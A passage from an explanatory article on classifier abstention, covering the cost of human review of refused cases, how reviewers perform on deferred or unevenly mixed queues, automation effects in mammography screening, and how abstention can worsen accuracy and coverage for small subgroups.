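A refusal has a loss of 1 only if the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs on a share $e$ of refused inputs, the average loss per refusal is $1+10e$. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time doubles the loss to 2, and the best threshold on the validation data falls from 1 to about 0.6. If the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, refusing everything in case C gives a loss of 3.00 per input, the same as answering everything.

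Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, applied similar costs to 15 datasets on problems such as fraud and equipment failure, with a missed case costing 10 and a false alarm 1. Their most cautious system referred 72% of cases to people and had an average cost of 0.021, compared with 0.340 for answering every case. The 0.021 is too low to include a realistic cost for the reviews. The saving is 0.44 per referral, so referral is worthwhile only if a review costs less than that. The paper reports higher break-even review costs, rising from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case rises from 5 to 50, which are hard to reconcile with its own averages. It also finds that the savings last only while reviewers err on less than 18% of referred cases.

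Reviewers can do much worse than that on hard cases. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. The clinicians saw a model's prediction for each cause, but for some clinicians the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and told them that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld.

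| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. They also rated these cases as harder. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

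Every clinician did the unaided cases first, which weakens the comparison with no AI. The result still casts doubt on simulations that assume people handle a case the AI refuses as they would without AI.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), was more encouraging. People classified images on which a model had deferred. They were right 61.9% of the time when told only that it had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Seeing the model's prediction as well lowered their accuracy. The paper suggests that the deferral message made people concentrate harder. People told only of the deferral saw none of the model's answer, whereas the clinicians still saw predictions for the other causes, which may have drawn their attention away from the missing one.

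### How the mix of refusals affects reviewers

A shift can change which inputs the classifier refuses as well as how many. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on chest X-rays, 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. A threshold on the largest predicted probability refused about 10% of all images but 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. That may be desirable, since a doctor then sees those images, but it also means that collapsed lungs make up a disproportionate share of the doctor's queue.

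They then tested how an unbalanced queue affects people's accuracy. Each of 226 participants sorted 150 refused galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth images when half the queue was smooth, but only 62% when 90% of it was. The same happened with non-smooth images, so people did worst on whichever class made up most of their queue. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and switched answers without good reason after giving the same one many times in a row.

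The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so a trained analyst might do better. But the finding counts against using reviewers' accuracy from before a shift to decide how heavily to weigh refusals after it. Pesenti and colleagues recommend warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

### Reliance on the answers that remain

People may also pay less attention to inputs that the classifier did answer. The largest recent evidence comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The software tagged clearly unsuspicious examinations as normal, left uncertain ones unclassified, and warned radiologists if they passed an examination that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists still read every examination.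 With the software, they detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for unclassified ones. Part of the difference is probably because the tagged examinations were easier, and the study has no reading times without the software for comparison.

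Among examinations that the software considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (13 per 100,000) when they used the software and 25 in 107,164 (23 per 100,000) when they did not. The difference could be due to radiologists paying less attention when they used the software, to chance, or to how they chose when to use it. They sent about 5% of these examinations to a consensus conference in both groups, which suggests that they were still looking for problems when they used the software.

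In the same study, coverage overstates the work saved because the tagged examinations were quicker to read. With the software, they took an average of 39 seconds each, compared with 67 for the rest. Skipping all the tagged examinations, 59% of the total, would have saved radiologists only about 46% of their reading time. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* adds that in Norway even halving the screen-reading would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds and screen-reading is one of many tasks.

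### When a refusal does harm

A refusal can hurt someone, for example by delaying a benefit payment or a diagnosis. Suppose a refusal carries a loss of 3 instead of 1, while an error still carries a loss of 10. The classifier should now answer whenever its chance of error is below 30%. In case A the old threshold is again the best, with a loss of 1.57, compared with 1.96 for holding the risk at 2.1%. In case D the best threshold gives a loss of 2.42 and refusing everything gives 3.00, so switching the classifier off no longer makes sense. A strict risk cap is the worst of the three policies here because it doesn't count the harm to the person refused.

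Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution might even abstain on purpose, using uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid. If those people were a small share of applicants, pooled coverage would not reveal this, but a separate coverage floor for each group would.

### The worst-served group

Abstention can also harm a group through the answers it does receive. The reason lies in the signed confidence that Jones and colleagues use, which is negative for wrong predictions. If $F$ is its cumulative distribution in a group, accuracy at threshold $t$ is

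$$\frac{1-F(t)}{F(-t)+1-F(t)}$$

The classifier answers correctly in the tail above $t$ and wrongly in the tail below $-t$. Raising $t$ shrinks both tails. If the distribution is normal, the wrong tail shrinks proportionally faster when the mean is above zero, and the correct tail does when the mean is below zero.

Suppose signed confidence follows $N(1,1)$ for 90% of people and $N(-0.25,1)$ for a small group that makes up the other 10%.

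| Threshold | Overall coverage | Overall accuracy | Small group's accuracy | Small group's share of silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| 2 | 15% | 97% | 23% | 77% |

Each time the threshold rises, the classifier improves on the usual measures, but its answers for the small group become less accurate, and most of the remaining errors fall on that group.

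Jones and colleagues found this pattern in one of five datasets, the celebrity photographs. In three others, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as abstention increased. One of these three was a set of chest X-rays, where the worst group was patients with fluid around the lung but no support device such as a chest tube, who may not have been treated yet. In the fifth dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstention helped every group but widened the gap between the worst two. At half coverage, the worst group's accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

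Newer models have the same problem. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested image-text models on photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They described the classes to each model using either a list of 200 species or just the words "landbird" and "waterbird". The two-word description gave a weaker classifier. The score was the confidence margin. Each cell shows the risk at target coverages of 90%, 80% and 70%.

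| Model and class names | Worst group's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 31%, 28%, 24% | 13%, 10%, 7% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30%, 26%, 21% | 10%, 7%, 5% |
| OpenAI CLIP, two words | 57%, 59%, 61% | 28%, 26%, 25% |
| LAION CLIP, two words | 73%, 77%, 79% | 37%, 36%, 35% |

Abstention helped the worst group when the classifier's accuracy on that group was above 50% and hurt it otherwise, which matches the threshold in the 2021 argument.

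Sahoo and colleagues add that groups can differ greatly in coverage. With LAION CLIP and species names, coverage for the least-answered group was 22 percentage points below the average at 80% coverage. Using the largest logit as the score cut this gap to 4 points but raised overall risk from 7.3% to 9.2%. The same change raised the worst group's risk by 5 to 7 points on a second dataset, which shows everyday objects in six settings. An operator therefore has to check both coverage and risk by group on local data.

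Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained the classifier to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst, which made the groups' accuracies similar before any abstention. Refusing more then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. This training method requires group labels. For uncertain cases in small subgroups, *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses evidence from the broader groups they belong to instead of abstaining. This avoids concentrating refusals in small subgroups, but it could reintroduce silent errors if a subgroup differs from the broader group.
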